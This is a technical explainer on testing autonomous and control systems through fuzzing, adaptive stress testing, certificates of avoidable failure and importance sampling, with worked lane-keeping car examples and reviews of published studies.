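MDPFuzz first measures each starting state's sensitivity by changing the state slightly and seeing how much the reward changes. It selects sensitive states more often, mutates them and runs the policy. If the run fails, MDPFuzz records the failure. If not, it saves the new state for further mutation if the run was unusual or earned a lower reward than before the mutation.

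To decide what is unusual, MDPFuzz fits two statistical models to earlier runs, one for single states and one for pairs of successive states. It then calculates

d = p(s₀) × p(s₀, s₁)/p(s₀) × p(s₁, s₂)/p(s₁) × …

Here p(s₀) is the density of the starting state under the first model, and each fraction measures how typical the next step is. A low d means the run differs from earlier ones. This is a form of coverage, and the original evaluation reported that it helped find more failures. In twelve-hour tests of four systems, the full version beat one that used only the reward.

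Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found serious errors in the published MDPFuzz code. In a navigation task, the program saved a reference to each starting state instead of a copy, so by the end of a run the saved state had become the final state, which was often a failure or a finished task. In a walking-robot task, about 20% of mutations changed nothing. The code for the reward-only version was missing for three of the four systems. For the fourth, that version still did all the coverage calculations without using them, which slowed it down.

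The replication team reimplemented both versions from the published description and tested them on seven systems. They also varied the coverage model's three settings, in case the original choices had been poor. Both versions found faults, but in most cases the reward-only version found more. Mazouni and Gotlieb conclude that this coverage model doesn't help find more faults.

The reward-only version is still a guided fuzzer, so the replication is evidence against one kind of guidance, not guidance in general. It also shows how much a positive result can depend on which version is used for comparison. Calculating d alone requires 1 + 2M probability densities for a run of M steps, and a tester with fixed time could use some of that time for more runs.

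### What guidance costs

Suppose a blind fuzzer finds its first failure after B runs on average, and a guided one after G runs. If each guided run takes c times as long as a blind run, including the time to choose the test, guidance saves time only when

cG < B, or c < B/G

For requirement 8 of the transmission, B/G is 472/17, so FReaK is worth using as long as each of its runs takes less than about 27 times as long as a random one. For requirement 6, it isn't worth using even if the guidance adds no time to each run.

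In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) apply the same reasoning to an ideal guided method. They divide a program's inputs into k classes, so that the inputs in a class either all pass or all reveal the same error. The goal is to test classes that together contain a share x of all inputs. Random testing chooses inputs blindly and often tests the same class again, which the ideal method never does.

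We can derive their limit on c in a few lines. After n random tests, a class containing a share p of the inputs is still untested with probability (1 − p)^n. On average, this class adds p(1 − p)^n to the untested share. However large the class is, this amount is never more than about 1/(en), where e is 2.718, so all k classes together add at most k/(en). Random testing therefore brings the untested share down to 1 − x after at most k/(e(1 − x)) tests. The ideal method needs about xk tests, each taking c times as long, so it can be faster only if

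c < 1/(e x (1 − x))

For x = 90%, the limit is about 4.1. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, even a method that never repeats itself must take less than about 41 milliseconds per test. When all the classes are the same size, the limit drops to about 26 milliseconds. In simulations, Böhme and Paul found that the ideal method had to be considerably faster than their general limit suggests.

Böhme and Paul's limit applies to broad testing, where most of the classes are easy to reach by chance. They explicitly leave out methods that search for a single failing input. In the four-byte program, the crashing input is one in 4.3 billion, so a tester who wants to cover 90% of inputs can ignore it. The limit is therefore consistent with the million-fold saving on that program.

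Random testing is most productive at the start, when almost every test covers something new. Böhme and Paul therefore suggest starting with random tests and switching to the guided method once it is likely to find more per unit of time. In 24,000 simulated experiments, this combination roughly matched or beat the better of the two methods.

Simulations of closed-loop systems are slow, so the time guided search spends choosing each test matters less. If a simulation takes ten minutes, one second of calculation before each run makes c only 1.002. For simulations that take hours, the competition tool ARIsTEO builds a fast approximate model from sampled runs of the original, searches on that model, and checks any failure it finds on the original. If the original doesn't fail, ARIsTEO uses the result to improve the approximate model and searches again.

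Running tests in parallel favours blind sampling. A tester with 100 computers can start 100 blind runs at once, but a guided search that updates after every run has to wait for each result. PHYS-FUZZ selects 50 scenarios at a time partly for this reason. Larger batches keep more computers busy, but the fuzzer has to choose more tests before it can learn from their results.

### AutoFuzz and a car maker's tools

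Setting up a guided fuzzer also takes engineering work, which none of these formulas include. For their May 2026 review, *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues asked 21 practitioners at one car maker about 17 published studies on testing self-driving systems. One of the studies was about AutoFuzz, a guided fuzzer for traffic scenarios.

AutoFuzz uses the rules of the simulator's programming interface, so the simulator can run every scenario it creates. It changes and recombines earlier scenarios, and trains a neural network on the results to predict which new scenarios will lead to a different kind of traffic violation.

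The practitioners thought AutoFuzz was promising but couldn't readily use it because their tools didn't yet support large-scale simulation with scenarios they could change freely. Many of their scenarios were recordings of real drives, which they could search and modify only to a limited extent. A blind fuzzer that varies traffic would have the same problem, since it also has to change the scenario and simulate how the car reacts.

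The practitioners raised similar concerns about other methods in the review. Many of the methods required several complicated tools in sequence, and the practitioners doubted that all the generated scenarios were realistic. According to Song and colleagues, the practitioners also wanted a common framework for comparing the methods, because the published studies didn't make clear which would work best for them.

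## Which reported failures are real and worth fixing

Some reported failures are spurious, meaning they don't come from the system under test. Simulator faults, specification mistakes, and unrealistic scenarios like those that worried the car maker's practitioners can all cause them. Other failures are genuine but not worth fixing, either because no controller could have prevented them or because they are too unlikely to matter.

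### Impossible disturbances and broken assumptions

Every system depends on environment assumptions, the conditions under which its designers expect it to work. Often nobody has written them all down, so a failing run may reveal either a fault in the system or an assumption the tester didn't know about. In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) tried to tell the two apart by learning simple rules that describe when a system fails and asking whether each rule makes sense.

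One example is an autopilot that has to bring an aircraft to a chosen altitude within 500 seconds in calm air. Fuzzing produced many failures. The method found that the autopilot always failed if, for the first 300 seconds, the pilot's pitch control was at −28 or below and the throttle was at 0.1 or below. According to the handbook for this type of aircraft, the pilot has to open the throttle far enough and keep the nose from pointing down to climb. These failures therefore can't be used to judge the quality of the autopilot.

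The method starts with random tests and uses them to train several statistical models that predict the safety margin of a new test. If the predicted margin is so far from zero that the model's usual error couldn't change the pass/fail result, the method records the prediction and skips the simulation. Otherwise, it runs the simulation and retrains the models on the result. A second program then turns all the results into if-then rules. On average, the rules classified 83% of tests correctly. They caught 88% of the failing tests, but 28% of the tests they marked as failing passed.

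A person still has to judge each rule, because the rule describes when the system fails but not whether the failure is acceptable. For example, the drone with the sign error would produce a rule such as "fails when pushed equally along both axes". No handbook lists that as a condition to avoid, so the rule points to a real fault.

Even a spurious failure can be useful. In another case, Jodat and colleagues tested software that divides a network's capacity among eight classes of traffic. Calls and video became unacceptable whenever three of the classes together carried more than 75% of their combined maximum. An expert confirmed that no design could have handled that load, but the 75% threshold gave the operators a limit to enforce. Invalid inputs can also come from a broken sensor or a pilot's mistake, so Jodat and colleagues recommend safeguards against them. The robot-arm developers had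 dismissed a bug because its input seemed implausible, but they later triggered it by accident.

### Failures that no controller could prevent

A fuzzer can easily make a self-driving car crash by having a slow car pull in just ahead of it, but sometimes no controller could have stopped in time. Chou, Sahin and colleagues (2018), in *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases*, therefore looked for failures that come with a certificate, a proof that some controller could have met the requirement from the same starting point.

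We can compute one for the lane-keeping car. Suppose the car now has to stay within 0.75 m of the centre at every step. The steering can move it by up to 0.2 m per step, and a gust can move it by up to 0.16 m. We start with the whole lane and remove every position from which the worst gust could push the car out despite the best steering. From the edge, the steering can bring the car back to 0.55 m, and the gust can then push it only to 0.71 m. No position has to be removed, so a suitable controller can keep the car in its lane from any starting point in it.

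The steady push of 0.16 m from the first section takes our car to 0.80 m. This failure is avoidable because our controller corrects by only 0.15 m at the edge of the lane, when it could correct by 0.2 m.

If gusts can push the car up to 0.3 m, we have to remove the outer 0.1 m from each side of the safe region, because a car there can't steer back far enough before the next gust. The car now has to stay within a narrower strip, so the same calculation removes another 0.1 m from each side, and after six rounds nothing is left. No controller can guarantee safety in this wind, because six such gusts in a row push even a perfectly steered car out of its lane.

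The positions left after this process form a controlled invariant set. Chou and colleagues computed such sets for cruise control and lane keeping, using variables such as speed, heading and distance to the car in front. They started many of their tests on the boundaries of these sets, where a controller has the least room for error.

They also computed the opposite set, the states from which disturbances can force a failure whatever the controller does. If the controller under test lets the car enter this second set, the calculation supplies the disturbances that then force the failure. The certificate still applies to the starting point, so the controller is at fault for letting the car leave the first set.

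Chou and colleagues applied this to Comma AI's open-source driving software, connected to a simplified model of a car. The cruise control never crashed, but it broke the specification in 44% to 56% of runs that started on the boundary, depending on how the car in front behaved, and in 15% to 43% of runs that started further inside. Most violations were for following too closely, with a gap of less than 1.7 seconds or less than 4 m.

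The lane-keeping failures may come partly from a mismatch between the software and the simulation. When the team used its method to choose the bends in the road, the original software left its lane in every run. After the team changed one equation in the software's vehicle model to better match the simulation, the software left its lane in less than 4% of runs. Comma AI has since replaced the lane-keeping controller, so neither figure describes its current software.

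For comparison, the team ran an existing falsification tool, S-TaLiRo, on Comma AI's cruise control 100 times. It found a failure in 68% of attempts, but found one that started inside the certified set in only 51%. A quarter of its failures therefore had no certificate. These may still have been avoidable, because the computed set can be smaller than the true one.

A certificate also depends on the limits assumed in the calculation. Chou and colleagues limited their car to comfortable braking, about 2.9 m/s². At 20 m/s, it then needs about 68 m to stop, so it can't avoid a stationary obstacle 50 m ahead. At the physical limit in their model, about 7.9 m/s², it would need only 25 m. The certificates also assume that the car in front brakes very gently, at no more than about 1 m/s².

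The calculation also assumes that the controller knows the true state. If the lane-keeping car's sensor reads 0.75 m too low, the car appears centred when it is at the edge of the lane. The resulting failure would count as avoidable under the certificate, but no controller that relies on this sensor alone could avoid it.

The certified set can also help with the repair. Chou and colleagues used it to build a supervisor that overrides the original controller's next command only if that command could take the car out of the set. But this requires a model of the vehicle's motion, so it doesn't work for a complete black box.

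### Likely and unlikely failures

Some avoidable failures are too rare to justify a repair. Adaptive stress testing accounts for this with a log p(w) term in its reward, which favours likely disturbances. In the 2020 version by Lee's team, every failure gets the same large bonus, however severe the collision. Once the search has found a failure, it can only improve its score by finding a more likely one.

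For the lane-keeping car, a gust of w lowers the score by w²/(2σ²) points compared with no wind. The steady push of 0.16 m lowers it by 64 points in total, while the gusts that build up at the end of the run lower it by about 10, so the program would rank the late gusts higher.

This preference depends on how the tester models the wind. If the model draws one wind strength and holds it for the whole run, the penalty for the same steady push is only 1.3 points. Assumptions about persistence can make the same failure look extremely unlikely or ordinary, so testers should check them before dismissing it.

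Lee's team tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres. The prototype didn't expose its internal state, so the search couldn't save a promising situation and return to it later. Instead, the search chose the seeds for the simulator's random numbers and could recreate any earlier moment by replaying the seeds from the start. It gave more simulations to the seed sequences with the best scores so far, plus some to sequences it had rarely tried.

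A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft broke the separation rule from the first section. The search found failures in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 simulations per encounter, and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters, using 1,000 per encounter. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, direct sampling found none when given the same computing time as the search, up to about 40 minutes. The comparison didn't include a stressed distribution, so we can't tell whether simply exaggerating the manoeuvres would also have worked.

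Many of the failures involved behaviour that pilots rarely show. In some, two aircraft were about to pass safely at different heights when one suddenly accelerated towards the other. Lee's team judged this even less likely than their model implied, because the simulator left out the early traffic alerts that real pilots receive. This failure is real but may not be worth fixing, because making ACAS X intervene sooner would have produced more unnecessary alerts in ordinary flights.

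A far more important failure occurred when three aircraft met. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, telling one to climb and the other to descend. With three aircraft, each could receive conflicting messages from the other two, and ACAS X then told all three to follow the same climb rate. The published example had a probability density almost six billion times that of another three-aircraft failure of nearly the same length. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

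The team also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but TCAS, the older system it was due to replace, did not. If another system handles nearly the same encounter, the failure was probably avoidable. This comparison doesn't require computing a certificate, but it is weaker evidence than one, because the pilots' manoeuvres can differ once the two systems give different advice. Across 2,700 starting situations, the search found 28 near-collisions that occurred only with ACAS X. The reverse search found 39 that occurred only with TCAS.

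These results concern prototypes. The aviation standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the next standard in September 2018. Adaptive stress testing is still used, for example in Lipkis and Agogino's 2025 method.

### Faults in the simulator and the specification

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *DriveFuzz*, found simulator faults while testing two self-driving systems, Autoware and Behavior Agent, in the driving simulator CARLA. Their guided fuzzer, DriveFuzz, starts with a route on an empty road in sunny weather. In each cycle, it adds a vehicle, a pedestrian or a slippery patch of road and tries several random variations of the scenario. It then keeps the variation with the worst driving score and adds something else to it. The score is

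score = −(A + B + T + O + U + c/d)

Here A, B and T count the moments of hard acceleration, hard braking and hard turning. O counts the moments when the car turned more sharply than it steered, and U counts the moments when it turned less sharply. The distance d is the closest the car came to any other road user, and c sets how much that distance matters. Braking counts as hard above 0.6 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

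DriveFuzz also has rules against impossible scenarios. Vehicles and pedestrians must start at least a few metres apart. Other vehicles can go no faster than 20 mph, and pedestrians no faster than 6 mph. A pedestrian can walk or stand still throughout, but can't wait for the car and jump out at the last moment.

In six-hour tests of Autoware, DriveFuzz recorded an average of 19 cases of misbehaviour with the score and 10 without it. Kim and colleagues found 33 new bugs overall: 17 in Autoware, 13 in Behavior Agent and 3 in CARLA. The developers had confirmed 10 by publication.

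In one of the CARLA bugs, Autoware turned left at a junction, drifted off its path and hit a building. The log showed that Autoware had steered further left as the car drifted, but CARLA hadn't applied the commands properly. In another, CARLA's map listed a dead end blocked by gas tanks as a usable lane, and cars got stuck there. The third occasionally made the simulation's results inconsistent.

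Kim and colleagues traced each failure through the software to find its cause. They checked whether the sensors had read the surroundings accurately and whether the software had interpreted the readings correctly, planned a feasible path, and sent suitable commands. If all of these were correct and the car still crashed, they could look for the cause in the simulator. Tracing failures this way takes manual work and access to the system's internal messages, although the fuzzer needs neither.

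About one new bug in 11 was in the simulator. The share of reported crashes that were spurious could be higher or lower, because a single simulator bug can cause many crashes or almost none. Simulator faults can also hide failures. When the team deliberately steered the car out of its lane 100 times, CARLA's lane sensor missed four.

The specification can also be wrong. DriveFuzz reports a traffic violation if the car crosses a line, even to avoid a collision. In four of the bugs, the car failed to avoid another vehicle that ran into it from behind or from the side. Kim and colleagues classify these as missing features, since neither system tried to move out of the way. A tester who holds the car responsible only for collisions it causes would not count them as bugs. The false alarms from SaFUZZ's decision tree were a similar problem.

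DriveFuzz uses a single simulator, but some later methods run each scenario in several detailed simulators and discard failures that only one of them produces. This takes more computation, and it can't filter out failures caused by errors that all the simulators share.

### Repeat runs and the test track

Replaying the recorded disturbances should reproduce a failure exactly, but the result sometimes changes because the driving software's processes exchange messages at slightly different times or because the simulator is inconsistent. Testers call a test flaky if it can pass or fail without any deliberate change.

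How much results vary between runs of the same scenario depends on the setup. The Husky robot's results varied, but Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, saw little flakiness in early tests with two detailed driving simulators.

A failure that doesn't recur may still be real. If a scenario fails 5% of the time, five repeat runs will all pass with probability 0.95^5, or about 77%. Even 20 repeat runs will all pass about 36% of the time. Guided search makes failures that don't recur more common, because it tries many scenarios and keeps the worst results, some of which were due to chance. A tester should record how often a failure recurs and not discard it after one clean run.

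DriveFuzz records every message between the simulator and the driving software, so engineers can replay a failure even if the simulation is inconsistent. The replay can show what went wrong, but engineers need a new closed-loop simulation to test a repair, because recorded sensor readings don't react to new steering commands.

A failure that recurs in simulation may not occur with a real vehicle. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked this at a test track in California. They built a detailed copy of the site in a simulator from laser scans and photographs. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and then continues. The tests varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they hesitated.

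The team sampled these values at random, sorted the simulated runs into safe and unsafe, and repeated representative cases on the track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy. Five of the eight track runs based on simulated failures were unsafe, and in one the car hit the dummy. Of the track runs based on safe simulations, 93.3% were safe.

An unsafe track run was about nine times as likely after an unsafe simulation as after a safe one, although three of the eight simulated failures didn't recur on the track. With only eight runs, the true share that recurs could be from about 25% to 90%. Fremont and colleagues also found that repeated track runs of the same case varied more than repeated simulations did, so one safe track run doesn't prove that a simulated failure was spurious.

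This was one scenario at a site the team had copied in great detail, so other simulators may do worse. Results were similar in the more recent drone study by Chambers and Russell Bernal, where four of six simulated faults recurred on a real drone.

### Combining cheap and accurate simulators

Detailed simulators take longer to run, so testers are often tempted to use a simple one. SimFusion chooses which simulator to use for each test. Sorokin and colleagues tried it on two self-driving systems, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX. The accurate simulators model the car's physics in detail. The others use a simplified model of its motion and run about two to four times as fast. The simplified simulator for Autoware Mini also gives the software the exact position of every obstacle.

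The team first ran 592 scenarios in both low-fidelity and high-fidelity simulators. The verdicts agreed in 78.5% of scenarios for one system and 62.3% for the other. These figures overstate the reliability of the low-fidelity simulators, because nearly all the agreement was on safe runs. Both kinds of simulator reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. Fewer than one in ten of the failures reported by the low-fidelity simulators also occurred in the high-fidelity ones. The low-fidelity simulators also missed at least three-quarters of the failures the high-fidelity ones found.

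SimFusion uses these paired runs to train a program that predicts, from a new scenario's settings, whether the two simulators will agree. If the program predicts agreement with enough confidence, SimFusion runs the scenario in the faster simulator. Otherwise, it uses the accurate one. A guided search then changes and recombines the most dangerous scenarios. The table compares SimFusion with three alternatives, counting only failures confirmed in the accurate simulator.

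| Scenario | Cheap simulator only | Accurate simulator only | Predicted margins | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian crosses ahead | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| A slower car cuts in | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| The car changes lanes on a motorway | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

(Average number of failures found over six searches, each lasting between 2.5 and 6 hours.)

The "predicted margins" column shows results for a method adapted from Jodat and colleagues, which skips a simulation when a statistical model predicts the result with high confidence. SimFusion found about 1.6 times as many failures overall. The comparison didn't cover the earlier work's rules for explaining spurious failures, so it doesn't replace that part.

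Most of SimFusion's advantage over the accurate simulator alone seems to come from using two simulators, although Sorokin and colleagues attribute it to SimFusion's predictions. SimFusion found more than twice as many failures as the accurate simulator alone, but only 17% more for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX than a version that chose between the two simulators at random. A tester could try random mixing first, because it needs no training data, whereas collecting the paired runs for SimFusion took 7.4 hours for Autoware Mini.

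SimFusion still misses failures. Sorokin and colleagues sampled tests that had passed in the low-fidelity simulator and reran them in the high-fidelity one, where 20% failed in the pedestrian scenario and 16% in the motorway scenario. Confirming reported failures in a better simulator removes false alarms, but testers also have to recheck some of the passes to find missed failures.

### Reducing a failure to its essential disturbances

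A failing run usually includes many disturbances that did not contribute to the failure. Testers can find the essential ones by removing disturbances, rerunning the simulation and restoring any whose removal makes the run pass.

Suppose the lane-keeping car ends 0.80 m to the left of the centre in tripled wind. The tester sets the first 30 gusts to zero, and the car still fails. The tester then removes the last 20 one at a time, and finds that the car still fails without 17 of them. The three that remain are a gust of 0.35 m at the fourth-last step, one of 0.40 m at the third-last and one of 0.35 m at the last. Together they push the car to

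0.512 × 0.35 + 0.64 × 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.785 m

After 21 extra runs, the engineer has to explain three gusts instead of 50. The reduced run is also much more likely than the original. On the scale used for adaptive stress testing, where lower scores mean more likely runs, it scores about 20, while a typical run in tripled wind scores about 225. The most likely failure scores only about 10 but needs many small gusts, so reducing the number of disturbances does not necessarily find the most likely failure.

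This method works less well when the cause is persistent. If we reduce the steady push of 0.16 m in the same way, we have to keep all of the last 13 gusts, because removing any one of them leaves the car within 0.75 m. It is hard to see from a list of 13 gusts that the wind kept blowing from one side, so the tester should also try replacing the remaining disturbances with a single constant one.

Removing a disturbance can also change everything that happens afterwards, especially if other drivers react to the car, so the run may then fail for a different reason. After each removal, the tester should check that the car still breaks the same rule in much the same way.

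### Grouping duplicates

Fuzzers often report the same fault many times. DriveFuzz recorded an average of 19 cases of misbehaviour in six hours, and Kim and colleagues traced them all to three bugs. SimFusion's 247 failures with the crossing pedestrian came from varying only the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian set off, so many of them are probably near-duplicates.

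Lee's team sorted their near-collisions by hand, but Sorokin and colleagues used a clustering program. It grouped failures with similar measurements, such as the closest distance, the car's top speed and its hardest braking. SimFusion's failures covered 88% to 100% of the groups found by any method, compared with 60% to 83% for the accurate simulator alone. This suggests that SimFusion found a wider range of failures, not just more copies of the same ones.

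Grouping failures by outcome can put different bugs in the same group or split one bug across several. For example, one of the bugs in Behavior Agent made the car attempt impossible manoeuvres to return to a point it had missed, which led to a collision in some runs and a lane departure in others.

A better way to test whether failures share a cause is to fix one and rerun all the other saved failures, including those in other groups. Those that now pass probably had the same cause, provided they failed consistently before the repair. Any that still fail need a separate explanation, however similar they look.

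## What the results say about the chance of failure in use

After testers discard the spurious failures and group the duplicates, dividing the remaining failures by the number of runs gives the failure rate under the disturbances they chose, not the risk in use. For the lane-keeping car in doubled wind, that rate is 2.4%. In nominal wind, the car fails in only 6.8 runs per million, about 3,600 times less often.

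The probability density that adaptive stress testing calculates for a failure isn't a measure of risk either. *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) points out that the density describes one exact sequence of disturbances and leaves out all the similar sequences that also fail. These densities can be tiny, so reporting them without context can make a system look exceptionally safe.

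### Importance weights

Testers can convert stressed results into a nominal failure rate if they know both distributions. The nominal rate P is the total nominal probability of all failing disturbance sequences w. Multiplying and dividing by q gives

P = sum of p(w) = sum of q(w) × p(w)/q(w), over all failing w

The ratio p(w)/q(w) is the importance weight of the run. The tester draws runs from q, gives each failing run its weight and each passing run zero, and takes the average. As the number of runs grows, this average converges to the chance of failure under p, as long as q can produce every failure that p can.

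The lorry from the earlier section on stressed distributions is an easy case. It would normally appear in one run out of 10,000, but the tester makes it appear in half of the runs, so each run with the lorry has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 10,000 runs, about 5,000 include the lorry and about 32 of those fail. The weights of the failed runs add up to about 0.0065, and dividing by 10,000 gives about one failure in 1.5 million runs, which is the correct rate for failures with the lorry. Direct sampling would need about 50 million runs to produce as many of these failures.

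### Why the correction fails in doubled wind

The lorry changes one probability per run, while doubling the wind changes the probability of all 50 gusts. The weight of a single gust w is

p(w)/q(w) = 2 exp(−3w²/(8σ²))

where σ is the nominal standard deviation. The weight of a run is the product of 50 such factors, or 2^50 exp(−3S/(8σ²)), where S is the sum of the squared gusts. It can therefore be anything from almost zero to 2^50, about 10^15.

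A typical failure in doubled wind has a weight of around 10^−21, but the weights of all failures have to average about 1/3,600 for the correction to work. That average depends almost entirely on failures with unusually weak gusts, which doubled wind hardly ever produces. In 10,000 runs, the tester would see about 244 failures, but the corrected estimate would usually be below one in 100 million, hundreds of times too low.

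We can calculate how many runs the correction needs from the mean squared weight. For one gust, this is the integral of p²/q, and

p²/q = (4/√7) × a normal density with standard deviation 0.756σ

The density integrates to 1, so the mean squared weight for one gust is 4/√7, or about 1.51. For 50 gusts it is (4/√7)^50, or about 950 million.

Only failing runs count towards the estimate. If the gusts had a standard deviation of 0.756σ, the limit of 0.75 m would be 5.95 standard deviations from the centre, and 2.6 runs in a billion would fail. The mean square of the values that the tester averages is therefore 950 million × 2.6 billionths, or about 2.5. In direct sampling, each run counts as 0 or 1, so the mean square is P, or 0.0000068. For rare failures, the number of runs needed for a given precision is proportional to the mean square, so the corrected estimate needs about 370,000 times as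 many runs as direct sampling, even though failures appear 3,600 times sooner.

The table compares this with other ways of drawing the gusts. Precision here means a standard error of 10% of the true failure rate.

| Gusts | Runs that fail | Runs needed for 10% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.0007% | 15 million |
| Doubled on all 50 steps | 2.4% | 5.4 trillion |
| Half the runs nominal, half doubled | 1.2% | 29 million |
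| Doubled on the last ten steps only | 2.4% | 420,000 |
| Shifted towards the most likely failures | 50% | 510 |

The figure for nominal gusts agrees with a published rule of thumb. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) says that estimating a failure probability of 10^−r with 10% error takes about 10^(r+2) direct runs.

Doubling only the last ten gusts produces almost as many failures as doubling all 50, and it needs 35 times fewer runs than direct sampling. The controller has removed most of the effect of the first 40 gusts by the end, so doubling them too adds little except variation in the weights. Delecki and colleagues note that the variance of such estimates grows roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions, though a well-designed proposal can reduce it.

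Mixing in nominal runs prevents a collapse. If half the runs are nominal, q is at least p/2 everywhere, so no weight exceeds 2, and the estimate needs at most about twice as many runs as direct sampling. Mixing gives a matching guarantee for finding failures.

### Shifting the gusts

The last row of the table keeps the standard deviation of each gust at 0.1 m and moves its average to the value it has in the most likely failure, with the strongest push at the last step. The car then ends 0.75 m to the left on average, so half the runs fail. If z is the car's final offset to the left in nominal standard deviations of 0.167 m, the weight of a run is

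p/q = exp(10.125 − 4.5z)

Every failure on the left has z above 4.5, so its weight is at most exp(−10.125), or 0.00004. No failure can dominate the average.

The mean square is again the integral of p²/q over the failures. This time, p²/q is e^20.25 times a normal density centred 4.5 standard deviations to the right, so the left limit is 9 standard deviations away. The probability beyond it is 1.13 × 10^−19, which gives

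e^20.25 × 1.13 × 10^−19 = 7.0 × 10^−11

Dividing by the square of the failure rate on the left, (3.4 × 10^−6)², gives a relative second moment of about 6.1. Subtracting 1 gives the relative variance of a single run, about 5.1, and dividing that by 0.1² gives 510 runs.

A tester who shifts the gusts only to the left gets a precise but wrong estimate of 3.4 in a million. This is half the true rate, because failures on the right almost never occur in the shifted runs. The weights look normal, and running the test for longer doesn't help. To correct this, the tester shifts half the runs to the left and half to the right, and calculates q as the average of the two densities, but this still requires knowing that there are two kinds of failure.

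### Learned proposals for highways and landings

The car is simple enough for us to calculate the best shift by hand, but for real systems, testers usually have to learn it from earlier runs. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) does this for a self-driving car on a simulated stretch of the I-80 highway in California with five other vehicles. The nominal distribution, built from recordings of real traffic, covers the vehicles' starting positions, angles and speeds, and 404 numbers in the neural network that controls the other drivers.

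They used the cross-entropy method. In each round, the program draws a batch of runs, picks the most dangerous (the worst 1% in the main experiment), and moves the proposal towards them. It weights the runs by p/q so that the proposal stays close to likely disturbances. The team restricted the proposal tightly to keep the weights stable. For example, the proposal could shift the average of each of the 404 numbers by no more than 0.01 and couldn't change their spread. In runs drawn from the learned proposal, other vehicles boxed in the test car, and the vehicles behind it were about 20% faster.

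The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as direct sampling. The team calls this a speed-up, but the results for the lane-keeping car show that more failures don't guarantee a more precise estimate. The variance of the estimate is a better measure, and it fell by a factor of 2 to 16 in tests of a driving system without a camera. For the rarest event in those tests, 100,000 runs from the proposal gave a rate of 20 in a million with a standard error of 9, compared with 14 for the same number of direct runs.

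That comparison leaves out the 500,000 runs used to learn the proposal. Direct sampling with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 5 in a million, so learning the proposal didn't help with this one estimate. It did help with the camera-based system, where learning took only 20,000 runs. For that system's rarest event, the learned proposal gave an estimate of 59 in a million with a standard error of 18 in a million, while direct sampling gave 113 in a million with a standard error of 46 in a million.

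Lipkis and Agogino's 2023 method starts with adaptive stress testing, in which a reinforcement-learning program learns which gusts push the system towards failure from any position. The tester then stops the learning, draws new runs in which each gust is either nominal or shifted by the learned amount, and corrects the results with importance weights.

The method was tested on an aircraft that drifts sideways in the wind as it approaches a runway. The aircraft doesn't steer, so its exact failure probability could be calculated, and is 4.0 × 10^−13. After 25,000 training runs and 10 million further runs, the method's estimate was 3.3 × 10^−13. This is close for so few runs, since direct sampling would need more than a trillion runs on average to produce one failure. However, the standard error was 42% of the estimate, so the range of three standard errors either side included zero.

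The estimate was probably even less reliable than this standard error implies. The method changes the gusts but draws the aircraft's starting position from the nominal distribution. We calculate that the most likely failures start about 5.3 standard deviations off centre. Only one or two of the 10 million runs would start that far out, so the estimate depends heavily on a few runs.

The way the method mixes nominal and shifted gusts also does little to limit a run's weight. Each gust has a 5% chance of being nominal, which limits its weight to 20, but the weight of a run with ten gusts can reach 20^10, about 10 trillion. If the tester instead made 5% of whole runs nominal, no run could have a weight above 20. Lipkis and Agogino warn that the method tends to underestimate the risk, especially if the program has only partly learned how to cause failures. They suggest calculating a separate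 upper limit on the risk from direct sampling.

### Newer methods

Delecki and colleagues' proposal depends on the state of the system. In their pendulum-balancing example, it learned to push the pendulum further in whichever direction it was already leaning, so a single proposal covered falls to either side. The same approach would push the lane-keeping car away from the centre, whichever side it is on. The weight of a run is still a product over all its steps, so a poor fit at each step compounds. In tests on four systems, the method estimated failure probabilities more accurately than direct sampling and existing importance sampling methods.

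*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* uses a more flexible generator, a diffusion model, which turns random noise into disturbance sequences. After training, two-thirds of the model's sequences made a simulated lunar lander miss its landing pad, and they covered most of the kinds of failure found by direct sampling. But the study reports no failure probability from the diffusion model. Its reference rate for the lander, 5.6 in 10 million, came from 2 billion direct runs, which would take 520 days on a single processor core. Even if a generator imitates likely failures very well, testers can't use it to estimate how often they occur unless they can also calculate the weights.

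*Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) calculates the probability of rare events. Its method steers an existing diffusion model towards a rare event. As the model removes noise, the method updates each sample's weight, copies samples with high weights and drops those with low ones, so it spends less computation on samples that hardly affect the estimate. The result is the event's probability under the original diffusion model, so it matches the risk in use only if that model describes real conditions accurately.

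Language-model agents have the same problem because they may choose thousands of words or word fragments in a row. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model will produce a rare output from a fixed prompt. They sample from a copy of the model with slightly altered parameters, trained to make the event more common. They warn that small differences between the two models at each step can build up and make the samples' weights extremely uneven, as happens with the car.

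To limit this, they monitor the effective sample size during training:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size of 200 failures is 200 if their weights are equal, and close to 1 if one weight is far larger than the rest combined. When the effective sample size gets too low, the training program keeps the copy closer to the original model. Checking it would reveal the collapse in doubled wind, but wouldn't reveal that a proposal shifted only to the left had missed the failures on the right.

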